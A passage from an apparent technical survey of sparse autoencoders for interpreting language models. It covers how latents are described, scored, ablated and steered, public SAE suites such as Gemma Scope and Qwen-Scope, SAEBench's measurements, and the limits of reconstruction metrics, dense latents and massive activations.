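where d_j is the latent's decoder direction. This takes no text at all, only the weights. It ignores anything that later layers do with the direction, so it tends to be more informative near the end of the model.

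For some latents, the tokens they promote are the only clue to what they do. EleutherAI describes a latent in a Pythia model that was active on prepositions, conjunctions and punctuation with nothing obvious in common. The tokens it promoted most were "her", "she", "herself" and variants, so it made a female pronoun more likely to come next.

### Automated interpretation and its scores

No one can name millions of latents by hand, so researchers have language models do it. In automated interpretation, one model reads passages with the tokens that activate a latent marked, and writes a short description of the latent. Another model then uses the description to predict where the latent is active in new passages.

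In simulation, the original form of scoring, the second model predicts the latent's activation on every token, and the score is the correlation with the true activations. Detection is a simpler task in which the model only identifies which passages activate the latent. EleutherAI used 50 activating passages per latent, five from each tenth of its activation range, and 20 random passages that didn't activate it. They scored the answers by balanced accuracy, the average of the model's accuracy on activating passages and its accuracy on the others. In a variant called fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model classifies whether the right ones are marked. The average of the detection and fuzzing scores had a correlation of 0.61 with simulation scores.

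Detection is much cheaper than simulation. At July 2024 prices, describing a million latents with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about $3,400. Scoring the descriptions cost about $2,540 with detection and $96,000 with simulation. With the smaller GPT-4o mini, the three figures were $160, $125 and $4,700.

A description can be too broad or too narrow. Suppose a latent is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad, but it could still get a high detection score, because few random passages contain the word. EleutherAI also asked a model to write new passages to fit each description, and for many descriptions, none of these passages activated the latent. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), from the company Goodfire, used a harder test. The scoring model had to pick the one passage that activated the latent from among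 four, where the other three came from latents with similar descriptions.

In a later experiment, EleutherAI tested whether descriptions could replace the SAE's encoder. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B a 32-token text and a latent's description, and asked whether the latent was active on the last token. The model recognised 42% of active latents and correctly rejected about 90% of inactive ones. Only about 50 of the SAE's 131,000 latents were active at a time, so a 10% error rate on the rest would produce about 13,000 false alarms. The researchers said accuracy on inactive latents would need to be at least 99.9%. Predictions of how strongly a latent was active were even worse, with correlations of 0.1 to 0.2.

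Most descriptions also cover only the text that activates a latent, not the latent's effect on the model's output. Goodfire found that many of the latents with the most influence on Llama 3's answers were active on punctuation or on the special tokens that structure a chat. Their labelling model described these latents as being about those tokens and left out the information about the context that the latents carried at those positions.

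A latent may score low because it has no clear meaning or because the description missed its meaning. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* makes this point and proposes measures that don't need a written description. High scores are also ambiguous, since some dictionaries with random directions get them.

### Changing a latent's value

All of the scores above concern when a latent is active. To find out what it does, researchers change its value while the language model is running. An SAE's reconstruction is imperfect, so they first split the activation into the reconstruction and the leftover error, x = x̂ + e. They then change one latent from its current value z_j to a chosen value v and leave e alone. Because the decoder only adds up directions, the new activation is

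x′ = x + (v − z_j) d_j

and the later layers run on x′ instead of x. Setting v to zero is called ablation. Fixing v at some other value is called clamping, and it is a common form of steering. Suppose a latent is inactive on the current token and its highest value on the training data is 5. Clamping it to ten times that maximum adds 50 d_j to the activation.

Ablation takes a separate run for every active latent at every token. Attribution estimates all the effects at once. The researcher picks a quantity L, such as the logit of one answer minus the logit of another, and computes its gradient g with respect to x. Ablating latent j removes z_j d_j from the activation, so to a first approximation it lowers L by

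z_j (g · d_j)

The attribution estimate can be wrong where the later layers are strongly nonlinear. Templeton and colleagues ablated every active latent on two prompts and found a correlation of about 0.81 between attribution and the true effect. The correlation between a latent's activation and its true effect was only 0.12, so the most active latents on a prompt are a poor guide to which ones most affect the answer.

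### The Golden Gate Bridge latent

In their May 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents. The larger SAEs made finer distinctions. For example, one San Francisco latent in the smallest SAE corresponded to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

In the largest dictionary, the five most active latents on the last word of "The Golden Gate Bridge" were for

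- the Golden Gate Bridge itself
- the word "bridge" in several languages
- phrases containing "Golden Gate"
- the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges
- famous landmarks, such as Machu Picchu and Times Square.

The first feature was the strongest. On other text, nearly all its highest activations were on references to the bridge, and some weaker ones were on references to similar bridges and other tourist attractions. Claude 3 Opus rated about 1,000 of its activations from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). It rated the strong activations as highly consistent with the description and the weak ones as less so.

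This test can't show whether the latent responds to every mention of the bridge, and the researchers had no rigorous way to measure that. As a basic check, they used the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, and the bridge latent had the highest average activation of any latent in each language. It was also active on pictures of the bridge, although they had trained the SAE only on text.

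The researchers then clamped the latent to ten times its maximum, and Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This was a real test of the latent's name, because the name came from passages where the latent was active, and it normally wasn't active in a conversation like this one. But the clamped value was far outside the normal range, so the result shows what the direction can do when forced more than what the latent does at ordinary strength. The researchers usually had to go beyond the normal range to get interesting results, perhaps because related latents are normally active together and they were changing only one. At around 100 times the maximum, the model tended to repeat a single token.

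Ablation tests latents at the values they actually take. Templeton and colleagues gave the model the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" and measured how much each latent pushed the model towards "Sacramento" over "Albany". The five latents with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. These match the steps a person would take to reach the answer. They would have been hard to find by activation alone, since the Lakers latent ranked 70th by activation and the California latent 97th. When the prompt asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team instead, the Bryant and Lakers latents still mattered, but the California and Los Angeles latents had little effect.

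The researchers call this example somewhat cherry-picked. On some other prompts, the latents with the largest effects mostly reflected the words of the prompt or the answer, with no visible intermediate steps. The researchers also chose the latents they rated with Claude 3 Opus, including the bridge latent, because their meanings were simple. For a broader test, they ran automated interpretation on 100 random latents and 100 random neurons. On average, the descriptions of the latents predicted activations better than the descriptions of the neurons did.

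### Describing a latent from its direction alone

In 2024, naming a latent meant collecting passages that activated it, and repeating this for every new SAE. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained a language model to describe a latent from its decoder direction, with no example passages. They give the model a fixed prompt that asks for a description and add the direction to its residual stream at a few tokens:

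h′ = h + α n d

Here h is the activation at one of those tokens, d is the decoder direction scaled to length 1, n is the average length of the activations there, and α is a strength, normally 0.2. They then fine-tune the layers after that point to produce the latent's description. The earlier layers stay frozen, so the direction keeps its original meaning.

The training descriptions came from Neuronpedia, and another language model filtered them for quality. The best version used Gemma 3 27B, layer 16, and 48,000 descriptions. Its descriptions of 1,000 latents held out from training agreed with Neuronpedia's 52.3% of the time, according to a judge model, compared with 1.6% before fine-tuning. Training on 1,500 descriptions gave 36.4% agreement. Agreement was 80.5% on 200 latents from the start of the dictionary, where Matryoshka training tends to put general properties.

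Performance was worse for smaller models and later layers. With 12,000 training descriptions, agreement for Gemma 3 27B fell from 48.1% at layer 16 to 24.5% at layer 53, and for Gemma 3 1B it was 3.9% at layer 22. At later layers, the model has less computation left to turn a direction into words, but each layer also had its own SAE, which may explain part of the difference. Without retraining, the best version reached 64.4% agreement on a narrower SAE from the same layer.

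A description that agrees with Neuronpedia's may still be wrong, because Neuronpedia's descriptions are themselves guesses from examples. The trained model's description sometimes seems better. For a latent that was consistently most active on the word "forever", Neuronpedia had "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and the trained model had "forever". But since the model learned from descriptions of activating text, it may also have learned to leave out a latent's effects on the output. Meng and colleagues didn't test the descriptions against those effects.

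### Agents that search for latents

AI agents can now carry out much of the search. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text, cats and clinical symptoms. For each concept, the agent had to find the best latent among the 131,072 in an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. It could write up to 64 test passages at a time and see which latents were most active or how particular candidates responded. It then submitted one latent, which the researchers compared with one that experts had selected.

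They scored each submission in three ways. Rank measures how prominent the latent is among all latents on text about the concept, with the expert's choice set at 100. Selectivity measures how well its activation separates that text from controls, including difficult ones such as English text about the Portuguese language. Steering measures how much more the model's output expresses the concept when they add the latent's direction than when they add nothing or a random direction, whichever baseline scores higher. The overall score is the average of the three.

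| | Rank | Selectivity | Steering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert choice | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 | 85.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 | 65.4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 | 62.9 |

These agents had the best score in at least one column. They came close to the experts at finding latents that respond to the right text, but their latents were about half as good for steering. Part of that gap may be because some of the experts' latents were public presets for steering.

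The agents were often good at designing tests but found it harder to interpret the results. Claude Opus 5 found a candidate latent for "cat" that reached an activation of 32.9 on sentences about cats, then tried it on "Copycat killer", where it reached 44.0. The latent was detecting the letters, so the agent rejected it. In one search for Portuguese, however, it wrote matching sentences in three languages and submitted a latent that was more active on the English sentence (4.5) than on the Portuguese one (3.8). Adding that latent's direction produced no Portuguese.

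A latent didn't have to activate strongly to steer well, either. The one GPT-5.6 Sol chose for Portuguese was fairly weak, with a rank score of 4, but its steering score was 88.8, slightly above the expert choice's 85.0.

### Why a latent that predicts a behaviour need not cause it

A latent can predict a behaviour without causing it, because both depend on something else, such as the difficulty or format of the question. Suppose a latent is active on obscure medical terms, and a language model often gets questions with such terms wrong. The latent will predict errors, but setting it to zero won't remove them, because the model will still lack the knowledge it needs.

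Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) tested this on eight multiple-choice datasets with Gemma 3 1B and 4B in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*. They trained simple classifiers on latent values at the end of the prompt to predict whether the model would answer wrongly. Between one wrong and one correct answer, the classifiers assigned the higher risk to the wrong one about 72% of the time (chance is 50%).

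They then looked for latents that might cause the errors. Many of the predictive latents also tracked the letter of the correct option, the order of the options, the wording of the prompt or the topic. Of 81,304 candidates, 2,205 passed the checks for these and other problems. They took the top 300 and kept 55 after examining how each decoder direction affected the logits of the correct answer and the strongest wrong one. They then changed one latent at a time on new questions, setting it to zero or its average value, or raising it by up to four standard deviations.

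Across 41,280 such changes to the text of the question or its options, 35 turned a wrong answer into a correct one and 36 turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The latents corrected 0.19% of wrong answers, compared with 0.06% for random active latents, and shifted the balance between correct and wrong answers somewhat more than the random ones did. But the direction of the effect wasn't stable when the researchers reworded the prompt or reordered the options.

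They also tried an adapted version of HalluSAE, an existing method that selects latents to detect false answers. Its classifier distinguished wrong from correct answers 77.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for classifiers built on random active latents. Information about likely errors seems to be spread over so many latents that almost any large sample of them works about as well. Changing HalluSAE's latents moved the logits far more than changing the other latents did, but in 3,650 attempts it corrected only five wrong answers and made nine correct answers wrong.

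Nourbakhsh and colleagues changed only one latent at a time, so the latents could still contribute to errors as a group. Goodfire often found several latents in Llama 3 that responded to similar text. Raising one was normally enough to bring out a behaviour, but suppressing the behaviour often required setting more than one to a negative value. They suspected that later layers can restore what a single ablation removes. They also found latents that had little or no effect, even though they looked much like the ones that steered well. They guessed that the cause was cross-layer superposition, in which case changing the latent would reach only part of the feature.

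## How sparse autoencoders became the standard comparison

When researchers propose a new way to model a language model's activations, readers expect them to compare its results with an SAE's. Vafaii and colleagues, for instance, compared their encoder-free method with three SAE designs.

An SAE is a convenient baseline because, like many newer methods, it takes one residual-stream vector at a time, so researchers can run both on the same data. It also needs no labels, so they can use it for comparison on any text, whereas they can train a probe only for a concept they have already labelled.

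The other reasons are practical. Researchers can download trained SAEs, load them with shared software such as SAELens (which McDougall and colleagues list for their suite), and browse the latents on Neuronpedia (2026). In *CE-Bench*, Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025) tested a new interpretability measure on 93 public SAEs instead of training their own. This saved computation and let them compare their scores directly with those of an older benchmark.

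A standard baseline is a convention that helps readers compare methods that were never tested against each other. SAEs would serve this purpose even if most of their latents were meaningless, so their adoption as the baseline is not evidence that they find a model's features. A new method that beats an SAE may also do worse than a much simpler method.

### The public dictionaries

The largest SAEs of mid-2024 each covered a single layer of a private model, either Claude 3 Sonnet or GPT-4. Lieberum and colleagues released Gemma Scope that August so that people outside the large companies could do more ambitious work. It has more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting versions with different L0s. For the two smaller Gemma 2 models, the SAEs cover three sites in every layer: the attention heads' output, the MLP's output, and the residual stream after the MLP.

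*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) did much the same for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. For each of the model's 32 layers, the team trained sparse autoencoders at the same three sites and a transcoder, each in two widths, making 256 dictionaries in all. They hoped the suite would become a "common language" for researchers.

Gemma Scope 2 followed in December 2025. It covers every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, with separate versions for the base and chat models. McDougall and colleagues stored about 110 petabytes of data to produce it, and the suite has over a trillion weights. In May 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team released the 544 SAEs described in *Qwen-Scope* (2026). They cover seven models, with two sets per model and one SAE per layer in each set.

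| Suite | Language models | Sites | Approximate widths | SAE design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B and 9B; three layers of 27B | Residual stream, attention, MLP (residual stream only for 27B) | 16,000 to 1 million | JumpReLU |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | Residual stream, attention, MLP | 32,000 and 128,000 | TopK, converted to JumpReLU after training |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B | Residual stream, attention, MLP | 16,000 to 1 million | JumpReLU with Matryoshka training |
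| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B | Residual stream | 32,000 to 128,000 | TopK |

The widest Gemma dictionaries exist only for the residual stream and mostly for a few layers of each model. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends residual-stream SAEs with about 262,000 latents and an L0 of 30 to 60 for most people looking for latents connected to a behaviour.

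Sometimes no public suite fits a project's needs. Six of the seven models in Qwen-Scope are base models, which haven't had chat training, and the Qwen team trained the SAEs on private data. He, Wang and colleagues trained their SAEs on public text, using the chat versions of three Qwen3 models. *REINS-SAE*, a 2026 release that accompanies a paper on refusals, includes residual-stream SAEs for Qwen3.5-4B, a size missing from Qwen-Scope.

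### What SAEBench measures

For a long time, most researchers with a new SAE design plotted reconstruction quality against L0 and tried to improve on the previous curve. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) combined this measurement with seven others.

| Measurement | What the researchers do |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Replace activations with reconstructions and see how well the language model still predicts text |
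| Automated interpretation | Have a language model describe a latent and then predict which passages activate it |
| Sparse probing | Train a probe for a labelled concept on only the one, two or five most relevant latents |
| Feature absorption | Look for cases where a general latent fails to fire because a more specific one has taken over |
| RAVEL | Change one fact about a thing through its latents and check that other facts stay the same |
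| Unlearning | Suppress latents for hazardous biology and check that the model loses this knowledge but keeps the rest |
| Spurious correlation removal | Set the latents for an unwanted cue to zero and see whether a biased classifier improves |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Set the latents for one class to zero and check that only the probe for that class gets worse |

Loss recovered compares three values of the language model's prediction loss: the ordinary loss H, the loss H₀ when the activation is set to zero, and the loss H* with the reconstruction in its place. The score is

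(H₀ − H*) / (H₀ − H)

If H is 2.5, H₀ is 12.5 and H* is 2.7, the SAE recovers 98% of the loss.

Feature absorption is a side effect of sparsity. Suppose an SAE has one latent for words that start with S and another for the word "snake". It can represent "snake" with one fewer active latent if the snake latent's direction also encodes the first letter. The S latent then fires on nearly every word that starts with S but not on "snake", and a researcher who reads its top examples would not notice the exception.

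For RAVEL, the researchers try to make the model say that Paris is in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. They encode "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE and train a mask that selects which latent values to copy from Tokyo to Paris. The score averages how often the targeted fact changes and how well the other facts are preserved.

The test for spurious correlations starts with a classifier that has learned to use gender to predict a person's profession. The researchers find the latents most closely related to gender, usually 20 of them, and set them to zero. If those latents hold all the information about gender and little else, the classifier should get better at predicting professions. The test is stricter than a steering test because setting latents to zero removes a concept only if the researchers have found all the latents that carry it.

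Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and of Pythia-160M, with widths from about 4,000 to 65,000 and L0s from 20 to 1,000. They found that better reconstruction doesn't reliably lead to better scores on the more practical tests. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK scored best on loss recovered at L0s below 100, and Matryoshka SAEs came fifth of seven. But at L0s of 40 to 200, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight measurements: absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL and the last two in the table.

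Width had mixed effects too. Wider SAEs generally recovered more of the loss and had latents that were easier to describe. But absorption got worse in every design (only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs), and most designs got worse at removing spurious correlations. The SAE with the best reconstruction could therefore be a poor choice for removing a spurious correlation. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about separate experiments, also questions whether reconstruction loss is a good guide to practical usefulness.

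These results come mainly from one layer of one model. On Pythia-160M, Matryoshka SAEs had no advantage at removing spurious correlations, perhaps because such a small model represents the relevant concepts only weakly. Sparse probing scores were too similar to distinguish the designs well, and only one of the existing unlearning tests was usable on Gemma 2 2B, which contains too little biological knowledge for the others. Karvonen and colleagues kept several tasks on which simpler methods beat SAEs, to cover many aspects of SAE quality. They advise against combining the eight scores into one because any weighting would be arbitrary.

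SAEBench is less useful for comparing an SAE with a different kind of activation model. For example, a model that describes an activation in words has no latents to set to zero.

Other benchmarks now use SAEBench as a reference. Gulko and colleagues scored SAEs by how differently their latents respond to two contrasting stories about the same subject. After they tuned the weight of a sparsity penalty to maximise agreement with SAEBench's interpretability score, the two scores put 77% of pairs of SAEs in the same order. This makes their score useful as a substitute that doesn't need a language model as judge, but the two scores could agree without either one tracking what the language model represents.

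### Google DeepMind's change of priority

In April 2024, the Google DeepMind interpretability team's two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic science on them. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced that the team was giving basic SAE research lower priority.

Smith and colleagues had reasoned that if SAEs were going to help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, SAEs should already make something new possible on an ordinary task. They tested SAEs on detecting harmful requests, and simple linear probes did better. They wouldn't have changed course because of this result alone, but other groups had reported negative results for probing, unlearning and steering, and most of the clear successes were in niche or contrived settings. They argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where SAEs beat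 simpler methods. They also doubted that researchers could fix all the known flaws, such as absorption, and weren't sure that a model has a single true set of concepts to find.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, the team also criticised how it had measured progress. It had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and judged them by the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. Perfect reconstruction would have been a clear success, but nobody knew what a smaller error meant for what an SAE could do. The team thought it would have learned much faster by testing SAEs on tasks. It concluded that SAEs are powerful for discovering things nobody was looking for, but that a researcher who already knows what to study is better off building a dataset for it.

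The team released Gemma Scope 2 the same month and said it hoped the suite would still be useful to others. The release is consistent with the team's change of priority, since Smith and colleagues had never called SAEs useless and were particularly hopeful about using them to debug strange behaviour. A public suite lets other people do this without paying for the training. It also made SAEs easier to use as a baseline, at a time when one of the main groups developing them had lost much of its enthusiasm.

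### What a fair comparison needs

The strength of an SAE baseline depends on which SAE the researchers choose. The SAE and the new method should use activations from the same layer and site. Lieberum and colleagues found that substitution loss was consistently higher for SAEs on the residual stream than for SAEs on MLP or attention outputs, probably because an error in the stream affects everything later layers read. A residual-stream SAE would therefore look worse than a new method tested on MLP outputs, even if the two were equally good.

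The training text also affects how well SAEs perform. Smith and colleagues had trained their SAEs on ordinary text instead of conversations, and suspected that this put the SAEs at a disadvantage on harmful requests. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed about half of the gap to the linear probes.

Many of SAEBench's scores depend strongly on L0, so a new method can seem better just because it uses more latents per token. Karvonen and colleagues recommend training several SAEs with L0s from 20 to 200 and comparing the whole curves. Comparisons also need to account for width, but the public suites don't always let a researcher vary width and L0 separately. Qwen-Scope includes two mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights on each token. For each model, it has a 32,000-latent SAE with an L0 of 50 and a 128,000-latent SAE with an L0 of 100, so if the second does better,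 the reason could be either the width or the L0.

Training tokens, computation and parameter count are hard to match simultaneously. Karvonen and colleagues gave every SAE the same number of tokens, so the widest ones used about 16 times as much computation as the narrowest. Their main training runs used 500 million tokens, far fewer than the billions used to train each SAE in Gemma Scope. Many scores were close to their final values after 50 million tokens, but a researcher who compares a briefly trained new method with a downloaded SAE should still report the number of tokens for both. The parameter count matters most when the new method is a language model, because a fine-tuned model with several billion weights may beat a much smaller SAE due to its size or earlier training.

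Whether a new method beats an SAE can depend on the SAE's design and age. The original ReLU design is the easiest to beat, since other designs outperformed it on five of SAEBench's eight measurements. Gemma Scope came out before Matryoshka SAEs, so a new method with less feature absorption than Gemma Scope's SAEs may still have more absorption than a current SAE.

Even papers that all report explained variance may define it differently. Lieberum and colleagues compare the reconstruction error with the error from always predicting the average activation, while He, Shu and colleagues compare it with the activation's squared length. Suppose the average squared length is 100, the average activation accounts for 50 of that, and the reconstruction error is 10. The first method gives an explained variance of 80% and the second gives 90%, for the same SAE.

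Training also starts from random directions, so a small difference between two methods may be due to chance. McDougall and colleagues included runs repeated with different random seeds in Gemma Scope 2, but only for four layers of each model and one combination of width and L0. For other public SAEs, researchers may have to train their own repeats to measure how much the scores vary.

When researchers search a dictionary for the latent that best matches a concept, they may find one that matches by chance. Suppose they have 20 texts, ten of them about the concept, and each latent has an even chance of being active on any text. The chance that a given latent matches all 20 labels is 1 in 2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. The widest dictionaries in Gemma Scope have that many latents, so on average one would match perfectly by chance. The chance of finding such a match among the 2,304 coordinates of Gemma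 2 2B's residual stream is about 1 in 455. Real latents are inactive on most text, so the exact odds differ, but a larger search is still more likely to find a chance match. Scoring the chosen latent on new texts prevents a lucky match from counting as a success. The larger dictionary may still contain a better candidate, so researchers should also report how many candidates each method had.

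## Evidence from reconstruction: how much of the activation is captured

Researchers train SAEs to reconstruct activations, so an obvious way to judge one is by how close it gets. There are two common measures. Explained variance compares the SAE's error with the error from always guessing the average activation, x̄:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Explained variance, like the squared error used in training, doesn't measure whether a reconstruction error affects the language model's predictions.

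Substitution loss measures that effect directly:

substitution loss = H* − H

As before, H is the model's ordinary prediction loss and H* is its loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation. Both are in nats, the unit for losses based on natural logarithms. A rise of 0.1 nats means that the model typically gives the correct token about 10% less probability.

### Why "loss recovered" flatters an SAE

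Many papers convert substitution loss into the "loss recovered" score from the previous section, where 100% is a perfect reconstruction and 0% is as bad as setting the activation to zero. But zeroing the residual stream erases everything the model has computed up to that layer, so even a poor reconstruction scores far better. In the earlier example, the ordinary loss was 2.5 and the loss with a zeroed activation was 12.5. An SAE that raised the loss by 1 nat, to 3.5, would still recover 90%.

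In 2024, Gao and colleagues proposed a stricter measure, based on how much computation it would take to train a language model that predicts text as badly as the original model does when it runs on the SAE's reconstructions. Their 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss, but with the SAE in place, GPT-4 did only as well as a model trained with 10% of its computation.

The two figures are so far apart because each further reduction in loss takes more training than the last. Reducing a model's loss from 2.0 to 1.5 can take many times as much computation as reducing it from 5.0 to 4.5, but both reductions count equally toward loss recovered.

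An SAE can also make an open model predict text about as poorly as a much smaller one. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, report a loss of 2.97 for Pythia-6.9B on their test text. Replacing the middle layer's activations with an SAE's reconstructions raised the loss to 3.20, slightly worse than the 3.19 of an unmodified Pythia-1.4B. Both models were trained on the same amount of text, so the smaller one took about a fifth of the computation to train. If zeroing the activation left the larger model guessing evenly among its roughly 50,000 tokens, for a loss of 10.8, this SAE would recover 97% of the loss. The SAE was small and trained on only 5 million activations, so a better one would do less damage.

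These figures are also for one SAE at one layer. Following a computation through several layers requires an SAE at each layer, and the reconstruction errors can build up.

Expressing the increase in loss as an equivalent reduction in training compute requires a curve of loss against compute for models like the one under study, which outsiders often don't have. This measure may also overstate how well SAEs capture the activations of large models. Most tokens in ordinary text are fairly easy to predict, so a large model might still predict them well after losing much of its internal structure.

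### What a wider dictionary buys

Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4 and fitted a formula for the unexplained share of the variance, given n latents of which k are active at a time:

exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The first term shrinks as the SAE gets wider. The second doesn't depend on width at all, so it acts as a floor. Putting some typical values into the formula gives the following unexplained shares:

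| Active latents | 32,768 latents | 1 million | 16 million | Unlimited width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 47% | 36% | 30% | 20% |
| 128 | 39% | 28% | 23% | 18% |

With 32 active latents, each doubling of the width removes about 11% of the first term. Progress is therefore steady but slow, and it takes more and more compute because wider SAEs also need more training tokens. The last column is an extrapolation. Gao and colleagues hadn't expected a floor, but the formula fitted much better with one. They suggested that activations may contain some unstructured noise, which a dictionary can't compress.

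Some of the improvement with width is also less impressive than it looks, because the same number of active latents carries more information in a wider SAE. Specifying one latent out of 32,768 takes 15 bits, while specifying one out of 16 million takes 24. Gao and colleagues concluded that comparing the errors of SAEs with different widths isn't really fair.

### The error is not just noise

Part of the error floor can be predicted from the activation, which would not be possible if the floor were pure noise. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this with the public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 activations and checked them on another 97,000. In most layers, a regression on the activation predicted 70% to 95% of the variation in the size of the error. A second regression, for the error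 vector itself, explained 15% to 72% of its variance, depending on the SAE. Wide SAEs also tended to do badly on the same tokens as narrow ones.

A more likely explanation for this than shrinkage is that the SAEs mostly fail to learn some large groups of directions. The reconstructions were about 10% too short, but if the regression had only been correcting their length, the predicted errors would have pointed in the same direction as the activations. The cosine similarity between the two was about 0.5 instead of 1.

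Nonlinear error is the part of the error that the regression couldn't predict. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, SAEs with more latents and the same L0 had less linear error but about as much nonlinear error. If missing features were the main cause of nonlinear error, adding latents should have reduced it.

Several other tests supported the same conclusion. A new SAE trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of that error's variance unexplained, while one trained on the linear error left 54%. The first SAE's latents were also somewhat harder to interpret. A slower and more accurate encoder reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but barely affected the nonlinear part. Both kinds of error raised the substitution loss roughly in proportion to their size, so leaving out the nonlinear part also makes the language model's predictions worse.

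The differences between the two kinds of error are modest, and in other layers the nonlinear part of the error shrank somewhat as SAEs got wider. Still, the results make it doubtful that a bigger SAE alone could capture the whole activation. Engels and colleagues suggested, among other things, giving some of the activation a separate channel with no sparsity constraint.

### Latents that are active on much of the text

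SAEs seem to learn something like such a channel on their own, which is one reason to think it might help. Most latents are active on a tiny fraction of tokens, but some are active on 10% to 50% of them. Researchers call these dense latents, and many regarded them as a fault in training.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether training causes dense latents. They took an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the directions spanned by its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had very few dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, the new SAE still learned dense ones. Longer training didn't reduce their number either. Dense latents therefore seem to come from the activations, and a penalty on them, like the one in Gemma Scope 2, can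 only push the information they carry into other latents or into the error.

Dense latents usually come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. This makes sense because a latent's value can't be negative. If the language model has a direction for position in the sentence, negative near the start and positive near the end, an SAE needs one latent for each sign, and each is active on up to half of the tokens. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) proves that for data along a single line, the best SAE uses one latent if the data are sparse and two opposite ones if they are dense.

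Sun and colleagues worked out what many of the dense latents do. Some track how far a token is from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text. In layer 25, others make tokens with a particular first letter more or less likely. The latent for R was active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affected most began with R. One pair of latents affects how confident the model is in its prediction, without favouring any particular token.

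One group of latents, in the middle layers, appears to change meaning from one text to the next. In one text, a pair of these latents separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference. The researchers steered with this pair and asked a language model to judge which latent's examples the output resembled. The judge was undecided 4% of the time when the examples came from the same text, and 71% of the time when they came from other texts. If these latents mark whichever topic is current, no fixed description of them could be right. But the researchers couldn't rule out that each latent has a constant meaning too abstract to recognise.

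### A separate channel for the dense part

In 2026, Deng, Jin and colleagues, in *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, built the kind of channel that Engels and colleagues had suggested. In outline, the reconstruction becomes

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec + U(Vx)

where V compresses the activation to 24 numbers and U expands them again. All 24 can be active on every token. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, this removed up to 84% of the dense latents. It also improved two of SAEBench's scores, sparse probing and targeted probe perturbation, at the same L0.

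Removing the 24 dimensions raised the language model's prediction loss 7.5-fold, while removing the 787 latents of an ordinary SAE that best matched them raised it only 2.9-fold. The 24 dimensions also carried information about meaning. Without them, accuracy at classifying exam questions by topic fell from 98.7% to chance, but removing 2,048 latents related to the topics made almost no difference.

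These results come from one layer of one model. They also pose a problem for using SAEs to explain the whole activation, because the dictionary improves only by leaving a part that contains a lot of information to the channel, whose 24 dense numbers are no easier to interpret than the original coordinates. If ablating SAE latents leaves a behaviour intact, that may only be because the information is available elsewhere.

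### How a few huge activations distort the scores

In many language models, a few coordinates take enormous values at a few token positions, often including the first. These massive activations help attention heads direct their attention to one token when there is no useful information to retrieve. They also distort explained variance, as Delisle and Tan showed in November 2026 with ten models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs on the middle layer of each model, with four latents per dimension and 64 active at a time.

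Massive activations stretch the data along one direction, the first principal component or PC1. In these models, PC1 accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance. If its share is w, the unexplained share of the variance is

U = w × U₁ + (1 − w) × U₂

where U₁ is the unexplained share along PC1 and U₂ is the unexplained share in all the other directions. An SAE reconstructs PC1 almost perfectly, so U is close to (1 − w) × U₂. In Qwen 2.5 7B, w is 99.89%. The SAE explained 99.96% of the total variance, which sounds nearly perfect, but it missed 33% of the variance outside PC1.

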